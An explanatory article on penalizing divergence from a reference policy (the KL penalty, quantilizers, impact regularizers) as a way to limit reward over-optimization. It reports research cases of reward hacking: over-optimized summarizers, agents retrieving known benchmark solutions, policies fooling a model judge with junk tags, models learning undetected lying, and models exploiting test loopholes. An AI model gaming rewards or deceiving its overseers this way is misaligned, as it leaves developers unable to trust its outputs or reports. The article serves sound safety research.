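# Penalizing Divergence from a Pretrained Model as a Way to Limit AI Optimization and Impact

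## What it means to charge an optimizer for departing from a pretrained model

Penalizing divergence from a pretrained model means training an AI system with a reward that is reduced when the system behaves differently from an earlier version of itself. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before the reward training began, called the reference policy, and subtract more reward the further the new model's behavior moves from the copy's. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most developers who train language models on human preferences still used some form of this penalty in 2026.

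*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early example, used the penalty to keep a model's output from drifting too far from natural language. The penalty is also relevant to a larger problem in AI safety. A system that pursues a badly specified goal with great skill could do a lot of damage, whereas a pretrained model mostly behaves in ways that people recognize. Penalizing departures from that familiar behavior during training might limit the damage.

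### Policies, pretraining and reward

A policy is a rule that assigns each situation a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole reply. Asked for a joke, a model might produce a certain pun with probability one in a thousand and a page of legal boilerplate with probability one in a billion. Two policies differ when they assign different probabilities to an action in the same situation.

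A language model gets its first policy from pretraining, in which it learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. It produces a full reply by repeating this prediction. The resulting policy broadly imitates what people have written, and the training objective doesn't measure whether a piece of text is true or useful.

Developers therefore train the model further, usually first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training shifts the model's probabilities toward outputs that scored well. The score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers want but the training process cannot measure directly.

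The proxy can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the policy then trains against those predictions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the score, for example by testing whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. According to Lambert, RLVR was a small final stage in Tülu 3, an open training recipe that used about 10,000 prompts for it, while the developers of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 ran it at large scale until the model's results stopped improving.

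Penalizing an optimizer for departing from its starting model makes sense because that model is pretrained. In classical reinforcement learning, the agent starts by acting at random. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature, which is not behavior worth preserving. A pretrained model can already write, translate and answer questions before it receives any reward, and it could lose those abilities during optimization.

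### Why a proxy fails under pressure

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. They collected human comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained a policy against it. People preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had learned only from examples, the figure was 43%.

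To test the effect of stronger optimization, the researchers then used an earlier version of their reward model to train policies with different penalties for diverging from the starting model, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually people tended to like a summary less the higher the reward model scored it.

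One of the posts came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued in the same style, with several question marks and an obscenity. Other summaries from the same policy end in "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues point out that these texts still convey the rough gist of the posts, but they are plainly bad summaries, and the reward model rated them highly.

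The reward model was trained on a fairly narrow range of ordinary summaries, so its scores for this strange dialect were extrapolations. It also made errors on text closer to its training data. When human editors improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the edit less than two thirds of the time, while other human judges preferred it about three quarters of the time. Given a choice between a post's title and the same title repeated twice, it preferred the single title in only 58% of cases. Such errors do little harm while a policy produces normal text, but strong optimization pushes the policy toward them because they offer extra reward. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for penalizing divergence, since the penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

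The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. A later and more popular wording, which Lambert credits to Hoskin, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones of the same kind. The over-optimized summarizer did not overfit, since it kept getting better at earning reward on posts in general, but that reward was the wrong target.

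Reward hacking usually means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stagnates or falls. It long predates chatbots. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down instead. They also warn that better algorithms can make the problem worse, since a strong optimizer can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

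Automatic checks do not remove the problem, because a program can pass its tests without doing its job. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes an audit in which the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a benchmark of programming problems. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Those were test runs, but Rogero notes that when this happens during training, the high score reinforces the behavior.

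### Limiting impact and limiting effort

A penalty for departing from the reference policy could serve either of two aims, which *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists as separate research problems. One is impact regularization, which adds a penalty to the objective so that a system pursues its goal with few side effects. The other is mild optimization, which means designing a system that works "without trying too hard", so that it stops once it has done the job fairly well instead of searching for the best possible score.

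*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "impact regularizer" and gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and no one can list everything worth protecting. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider penalizing change to the environment in general, or giving the robot a limited impact budget. They expect side effects to be bad on average, because the current state of the environment may well reflect what people want.

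Mild optimization is about how far the system raises its proxy score. In the summarization experiment, a mild optimizer would have stopped while people still liked the summaries.

Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the other. Suppose the box-moving robot is perfectly mild and accepts the first reasonable route it finds. If the vase stands on that route, the robot breaks it without great effort. Mildness protects the vase only if the ordinary ways of moving a box are careful.

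Much of Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, is about the opposite failure. It imagines a very capable system told to cure cancer while keeping the world as close as possible to how it would have been had the system done nothing. Curing cancer lowers the death rate, so the system might cause other deaths to offset the change. It might also alter its own programmers so that they go on to do whatever they would have done otherwise. Such a system would score very low on its impact measure while optimizing as hard as ever. The measure has become a second proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. These examples are hypothetical, but the gymnastics summary is a real and much milder case of the same failure.

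The terminology here is somewhat confusing. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* uses "impact as a regularizer" to mean a guard against the extreme maxima of a roughly correct goal, which is close to mild optimization. It uses "influence-limiter" for restricting what a system can do to the world.

### Three devices

The KL penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. During training, developers take the outputs that the new policy produces, compute the logarithm of how many times more likely each is than it was under the reference, and penalize the average. The more heavily they weight this penalty, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less freely it can pursue reward. Practitioners also speak of a "KL budget", the total divergence allowed in a training run. Because the penalty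 applies to an average, it can stay small even when the policy makes a few rare outputs enormously more likely than they were.

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single action can become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* describes it briefly. The agent starts with a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. No action can then become more than ten times as likely as it was, and on average the agent causes at most ten times the harm the original distribution would have caused. In exchange for that limit, the agent gives up the highest-scoring action.

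A side-effect penalty applies to changes in the world, measured against a baseline such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. It penalizes a robot for breaking a vase whether or not robots of its kind usually break vases. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) judged the early results promising for some types of side effect, but said important difficulties remained.

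### What decides whether the charge works

The KL penalty and the quantilizer both depend on the probabilities of outputs, which are a poor guide to consequences. A software agent that starts answering in verse diverges far from its reference but harms nobody. The same agent could delete a customer database with one short command that the reference also occasionally produces, and incur a much smaller penalty. Amodei and colleagues noticed a similar problem with "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, under which a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit. So a penalty on behavior is, on its face, a way to achieve mild optimization. It limits impact only indirectly, to the extent that the reference's usual behavior is harmless.

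If the penalty per unit of divergence is fixed, a large enough proxy reward can outweigh it for almost any behavior, including one that was rewarded by mistake. A hard cap on divergence holds however large the reward is. Either way, someone has to choose the number. Stiennon and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, which took their summaries from good to gibberish, and found the turning point by hiring people to read the results. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that no one can locate this point in advance for general-purpose systems, and concludes that their optimization needs a principled limit, though the right size of that limit remains unknown.

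Amodei and colleagues suggested measuring a robot against a default policy already known to be safe, if not very good at the task, but a pretrained language model is not known to be safe. Stiennon and colleagues observed that training a model to imitate human text makes it reproduce low-quality examples too, and does not distinguish a made-up fact from an unimportant choice between synonyms. MIRI likewise warned that a quantilizer depends heavily on the distribution it draws from.

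In practice the reference is seldom the raw pretrained model. According to Lambert, it is most often a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning, so it can retain habits learned from earlier proxy rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. It traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers with goblins or gremlins in 76% of the datasets it audited. The habit spread to conversations that did not use that personality, and many examples of it turned up in the fine-tuning data for the later GPT-5.5. A reference model trained on such data would tend to mention goblins, and any successor that stopped mentioning them would incur a penalty,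 however slight.

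## How the KL penalty works

The KL penalty comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a goal with the lowest total penalty. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) studies systems that keep moving when nobody steers them. The passive dynamics of such a system are the probabilities of its next state without control. These are usually a random walk on a network, or random diffusion for a physical object. A controller can replace these probabilities with others, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the passive ones, plus a penalty for each undesirable state the system passes through.

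Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin where heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone gives an expected cost of 0.5. Forcing it to land tails every time avoids that cost but adds a divergence from the fair coin of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the coin lands heads 27% of the time, so the best controller under a KL cost is still partly random.

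Todorov used this penalty because it reduces the search for the best actions to a linear equation, not because it makes behavior safer. One of his applications even depends on outweighing the KL penalty. To find the shortest routes through a map of 190,914 internet routers, he used a random walk as the passive dynamics, though a random walk is not an example of good behavior, and added a penalty for every step before the destination. With a step penalty of 40, the KL penalty hardly mattered, and the results, rounded down, matched the true shortest path lengths.

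Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) showed that finding the best controls in Todorov's problems is a form of probabilistic inference, an idea that reappeared in later work on language models. In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) explain that the main restriction on these problems is that a controller can only bring about outcomes that could also have happened by chance, however unlikely.

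### From melodies to language models

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) replaced the random walk with a neural network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. This network's melodies were dull and often kept repeating one note. Jaques and colleagues froze a copy of the network, defined a reward based on some rules of music theory, and trained a second network to earn that reward while staying close to the frozen copy. The share of notes in overly repetitive passages fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

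A network trained on the reward alone kept almost nothing of what it had learned from real songs. The frozen copy assigned that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what notes picked at random from the 38 options would get.

The method worked less well on drug-like molecules. The trained model favored simple, carbon-heavy molecules, partly because the pretrained model already assigned carbon a high probability. The average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. A divergence penalty does little to discourage a shortcut that is already likely under the pretrained model.

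*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied the same penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In some tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and people judged only the style of the continuation, such as how happy it was. The developers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty helped define the task as well as serving as a safeguard.

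### The objective and its optimum

Write π for the new policy, π_ref for the reference policy, y for a reply and r(y) for its proxy reward. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Both averages are over replies from the new policy. The objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the same logarithm as the penalty:

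J(π) = −β · E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))].

The expression under π(y) is almost a probability distribution, but it doesn't add up to one. Let Z be its sum over all replies, and define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π_opt, which multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

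Under this formula, if one reply earns β more reward than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. A gap of 5β raises them by a factor of 148. β is only meaningful relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* accounted for this by rescaling the reward model so that its scores for the reference model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1.

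With a fixed KL budget instead of a penalty, the best policy is still the reference multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), with β set so that the policy uses the whole budget. The same β can produce quite different amounts of divergence across training runs, so for some experiments the GPT-2 developers adjusted β automatically, raising it when the divergence was above target and lowering it when the divergence was below. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for happy ones.

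In practice, training only approaches the optimum. In one test, the developers used an automatic sentiment score as the reward, so they could estimate π_opt by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, the trained policy still received clearly less reward than π_opt at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

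### A worked example with three replies

Suppose a model can answer a question in only three ways. It can give a short answer, which earns a proxy reward of 0, or a detailed one, which earns 1 and is what the designers want. Or it can produce a piece of confident nonsense that the reward model happens to overrate, and earn 5. The nonsense is a reward hack, and the reference produces it 1% of the time. The formula gives these optimal policies:

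| Reply | Proxy reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 5 | Optimum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0 | 70% | 64.7% | 23.5% |
| Detailed answer | 1 | 29% | 32.8% | 26.5% |
| Hack | 5 | 1% | 2.5% | 49.9% |
| Divergence from the reference | | 0 | 0.01 nats | 1.67 nats |

At β = 1 the hack becomes fifty times as likely as it was and makes up half of all replies. Without the penalty the model would produce only the hack. At β = 5 the hack stays rare, but the policy has hardly changed, and the detailed answer's share of replies has risen by less than four percentage points.

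The range between these settings is narrow. The hack makes up about 9% of replies at β = 2 and 99% at β = 0.5. The detailed answer never exceeds about 37%, because the hack starts to displace it below about β = 1.75. No choice of β can fix this, because the optimum depends only on each reply's reference probability and proxy reward, neither of which indicates that the hack is a mistake.

The penalty for the hack also has an upper limit. A policy that always produces it has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and no policy can incur more than that for this one reply. If the reward model gave the nonsense reply 10 instead of 5, the optimum at β = 1 would produce it 99% of the time, and the penalty would matter as little as the KL term did on Todorov's map of routers. How often such large errors occur depends on the tails of the reward's error distribution.

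### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula for π_opt has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

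Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimal policy is exactly the reference's distribution of texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Say the reference writes two replies equally often, and the first has a 90% chance of being inoffensive while the second has a 30% chance. The optimal policy writes the first three times as often as the second. At β = 5, the ratio falls to about 1.25. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in general, a strong penalty leads to a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to taking the reward as certain.

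Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is necessary even when the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, if one text scores higher than all the others, the best policy produces only that text, a failure they call distribution collapse. They argue that keeping a full distribution matters even for a translation or a summary, where only the best output might seem to matter, because a language model's most probable output is often a poor one and the distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

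They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximizing reward without a divergence term degrades language models, while methods that minimize a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well as the KL penalty. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success of training with the KL penalty. They admit that their account does not explain why reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence in experiments at the AI company Anthropic, and that it gives little help in choosing β.

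The most useful part of their argument for limiting an optimizer is the distinction between two kinds of failure. Developers can define the wrong target distribution, or they can fail to reach the one they defined. In the three-reply example at β = 1, the target is the policy that produces the hack half the time. This policy results from a correct update on false evidence, so a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

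### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty uses reverse KL, written KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over samples from the new policy, whereas forward KL, written KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over samples from the reference.

Reverse KL becomes infinite if the new policy can produce something the reference gives zero probability, so the penalty rules out anything the reference would never do. Todorov made this a rule of his framework and saw it as an advantage, since it prevents a controller from jumping straight to the goal through a physically impossible move. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, a neuroscience paper that uses the KL penalty to model mental effort, has the same rule.

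Language models get much less protection from it because their output layer normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the penalty is finite for practically every reply. The penalty also grows slowly as replies become rarer under the reference model. Making a reply certain adds 4.6 nats if the reference produces it one time in a hundred, and 13.8 nats if it produces it one time in a million.

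The KL penalty is much smaller for removing a behavior than for adding one. If the new policy drops something that the reference does with probability p and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is −log(1 − p). Eliminating the hack from the example would give a divergence of 0.01 nats, and eliminating the short answer, which is 70% of the reference's replies, would give 1.2. The small penalty helps when developers want to remove a bad habit, but it is just as small for losing a good one. If a software agent makes a backup before risky changes in 10% of its episodes, training can eliminate those episodes with a divergence of about 0.1 nats.

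Forward KL has the opposite bias. It becomes infinite when the new policy gives zero probability to an output the reference can produce, but rises only slightly when the new policy makes a rare output common. Ordinary training on example answers minimizes forward KL between the data and the model. Lambert also describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which forward KL from the original model, which the usual penalty does not measure directly, closely predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks (R² = 0.96).

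### Whole episodes and the probability of an event

A reply consists of many tokens, and an agent may take hundreds of actions before its task is over. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step:

KL(episode) = E[KL at step 1 + KL at step 2 + … + KL at the last step].

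The average is over the situations that the new policy actually reaches. Jaques and colleagues used this property to apply their penalty one note at a time. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that the Bayesian formula for the optimum also holds for whole trajectories, not just single replies. Each trajectory's probability is multiplied by the exponential of its total reward divided by β. In an unpredictable environment, an agent can only approximate this optimum, since it can't choose how the environment responds.

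Small differences therefore add up. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. But the sum does not depend on where in the episode the divergence occurs. An agent could match the reference exactly for a thousand steps and then add 4.6 nats with a single action that the reference takes one time in a hundred.

The environment's responses add nothing to the sum. A web server or database responds to a given command with the same probabilities whichever policy issued it, so these probabilities cancel in the ratio of π to π_ref. The penalty therefore does not include the size of the consequences.

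The divergence over an episode does, however, limit how far the probability of any outcome can move. Take any event that may or may not happen during an episode, such as the loss of a database, and let its probability be p under the reference and q under the new policy. The divergence splits into two parts, one for how often the event happens and one for all the remaining differences between episodes. *Quantifying brain state transition cost via Schrödinger Bridge* uses a similar split to separate the start and end of a path from the route between them. Neither part can be negative, so

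KL(episode) ≥ q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In the three-reply example at β = 1, the hack's rise from 1% to 50% accounts for 1.61 of the 1.67 nats, and the shift from short to detailed answers for the other 0.06.

A small KL budget usefully limits how much the probability of an event can change if the event is fairly common under the reference model. Pinsker's inequality implies that with a divergence of D nats, no event's probability can change by more than the square root of D/2. With 0.02 nats, the change is at most ten percentage points.

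For rare disasters the guarantee is much weaker. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, a budget of 0.1 nats allows its probability to rise to about 1.2%. One nat allows 9.5%, and the 10 nats that the GPT-2 developers allowed for a short, happy continuation would allow 76%. These are upper limits, and a policy reaches them only if the reward favors the disaster enough for the policy to use nearly the whole budget on it. But the limit falls only logarithmically as the event's original probability falls, so a modest KL budget gives real protection only against events that were extraordinarily unlikely to begin with.

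### Estimating the penalty from samples

There are too many possible replies to compute the divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from the replies the model generates during training. The simplest estimate, called k1, is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for each reply.

This estimate is right on average but noisy. In the three-reply example at β = 1, it equals −1.09 for a short answer, −0.09 for a detailed one and 3.91 for the hack, although a true KL divergence can't be negative. An alternative called k3 adds a correction, π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1, whose average is zero. The three values become 0.88, 0.004 and 2.93. Their average is still 1.67, but they vary less, so k3 looks like the better choice.

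Two papers from 2025 explain why it can be the worse one. Training mainly uses the estimate's gradient, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters should change to reduce the penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a good estimate of the divergence can have a useless gradient. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, or they can add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly. If they differentiate k1 directly, the part that involves the reference vanishes because it does not depend on the new model's parameters. What remains averages out to zero, so the KL penalty in the code has no effect on average.

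GRPO, the training algorithm behind DeepSeek R1, adds k3 to the loss. This still penalizes divergence, but not in the intended way. Under the correct gradient, the pull back toward the reference is proportional to log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which keeps growing as a reply becomes more likely than it was under the reference. With k3 in the loss, the pull is 1 − π_ref(y)/π(y), which never exceeds 1. For a reply that has become fifty times as likely, the first expression equals 3.9 and the second 0.98.

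*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that using k3 in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL, computed token by token. Forward KL puts only a small penalty on large increases in the probability of rare outputs. If the model in the three-reply example were trained this way to the optimum, the hack would make up about 79% of replies at β = 1 instead of 50%, and 7.4% at β = 5 instead of 2.5%.

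Shah and colleagues compared the variants by training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 mathematics problems with automatic checks as the reward. Adding k1 to the loss made some runs unstable, and subtracting k3 from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength they tried. The correct version, which subtracts k1 from the reward, was stable. Adding k3 to the loss was also stable but gave worse results. At β = 0.05, the correct version did better by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. These scores measure accuracy and provide little evidence about reward hacking. However, the differences between variants mean that two developers who report the same β may have applied penalties of quite different strength.

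## What the KL penalty does in training runs

Stiennon and colleagues had to pay people to read summaries to find out where optimization had started to do harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices, and then optimized GPT-3 policies against those proxies. Because the gold model could score any reply, they could track both the proxy reward and the stand-in for the true reward throughout a run.

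The gold score rose at first and later fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted for each proxy. For best-of-N, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the last term was b · d instead of b · log d. They chose the best-of-N formula using runs of up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results at up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats.

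The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. Divergence is the square of d, so a run has lost everything it gained when its divergence reaches about 7.4 times the value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

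Nearly all of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had diverged. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping it early. At a given divergence, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no measurable improvement in gold scores, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider.

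Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained. They also found that KL is a poor way to compare optimization methods, since reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-N did. This means a KL limit that is safe for one method can be much too high or too low for another.

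The same curve appears with direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy directly from preference comparisons and so have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of true reward and found that Gao and colleagues' formula fit these judgments with half the error of a quadratic curve.

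### How much divergence the data can support

Early in a run, the gold score grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence. If rewards are normally distributed, the explanation is short. Suppose that the rewards of the reference's replies have a standard deviation of σ. Multiplying each reply's probability by exp(r/β) then raises the average reward by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives

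gain in reward = σ · √(2 · KL).

Two nats therefore raise the average reward by two standard deviations, and it takes eight nats to raise it by four.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that no policy can do better than this in a simple model with normally distributed true rewards. They then add a second limit, which comes from the preference data. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M different replies, and the policy has no information about the quality of any others. The most it can do is pick the best reply it has data on, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as the square root of log n. With K as the KL budget and p as the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

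gain in reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise this ceiling, and the policy may optimize the proxy's errors. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the highest gold score reachable with each proxy fitted the square root of log M with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. All the policies in this experiment were made by selecting or reweighting replies drawn from the reference. A training run may get less improvement from each nat of divergence, as Gao and colleagues' comparison suggests.

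### Reward hacking with and without the penalty

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide some evidence that the KL penalty can do more than stop a run early. If that were its only effect, developers could simply end training sooner instead. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on three kinds of proxy reward. The first was an ordinary reward model for open-ended instructions, and GPT-4.1-Nano judged how often the trained model's replies beat a set of reference replies. The other two were for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, where either a fixed rule or a small language model checked the answers.

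| Proxy reward | Model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (win rate) | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model (win rate) | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model (win rate) | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule (math accuracy) | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule (math accuracy) | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge (math accuracy) | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
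| Model as judge (math accuracy) | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the reward-model runs, Ackermann and colleagues applied early stopping to every method, and the KL penalty still beat no regularization by 4 to 9 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that the penalty is equivalent to early stopping, although they also tuned the penalty's strength, which gave it an extra chance to do well.

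The benefit of the KL penalty depended on the proxy. When the proxy was a model acting as judge, the 1.5B policy trained without the penalty fell from 37.5% accuracy before training to 1.9%. Policies in these runs learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The penalty prevented most of this damage. When the proxy was a rule, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by about eight points.

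Gradient regularization, which doesn't use a reference policy, did better than the KL penalty in all seven comparisons. It relies on the idea that reward hacks often sit on narrow peaks, where a slight change to the model's parameters loses much of the reward. The method penalizes the squared length of the reward's gradient to steer training toward broader peaks. The program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In one set of runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

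The method's theory covers much less than its experiments. The proofs assume a continuous range of actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses among separate tokens. They also assume that the true reward changes only gradually between similar actions, but one wrong digit can ruin the answer to a math problem. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and add that a proxy might have broad regions of mistakenly high reward, which their method could even favor. A reward model that consistently gives long answers higher scores might have such a region. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters.

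*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, describes a different method, which changes the prompts. The model first writes replies to prompts that discourage a misbehavior, for example by asking it to be honest. Training then reinforces those replies as though they had answered prompts that permit or request the misbehavior. This teaches the model to avoid misbehavior even when its instructions allow it.

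In one experiment, researchers used a lie detector that caught 70% of lies to build a deliberately faulty reward model, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against it. Undetected lies earned the most reward, honest replies earned less, and detected lies earned the least. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by as much as 48.6 percentage points. A strong enough KL penalty prevented this, but reward improved less than it did with recontextualization. The recontextualized models achieved the highest true reward, which counted every deceptive reply as zero, and in one version deception fell slightly.

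Unlike the KL penalty, recontextualization requires developers to have some idea of which misbehavior to expect, though a vague idea may be enough. It can also do slightly worse than ordinary training when the reward is good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, 6.0% of replies were deceptive after recontextualization, compared with 4.4% after ordinary training.

A weak KL penalty may not prevent reward hacking at all. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on hard programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most of the settings tested, which were penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

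A rough calculation suggests that the penalty was too weak to outweigh the reward for cheating. Passing the tests earned 4 points of reward. Making a one-in-a-million cheat certain takes 13.8 nats of divergence, which at β = 0.02 subtracts less than 0.3 points. The comparison is only approximate because the training algorithm rescales rewards, but the penalty would have had to be many times stronger to prevail.

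### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

When a reward model provides the scores, divergence roughly indicates how far to trust them. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one is equally accurate however far the model diverges, so the penalty mostly restricts what the model can learn, as it did for the smaller model in the rule-based GSM8K runs. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the penalty now has a smaller role because verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models.

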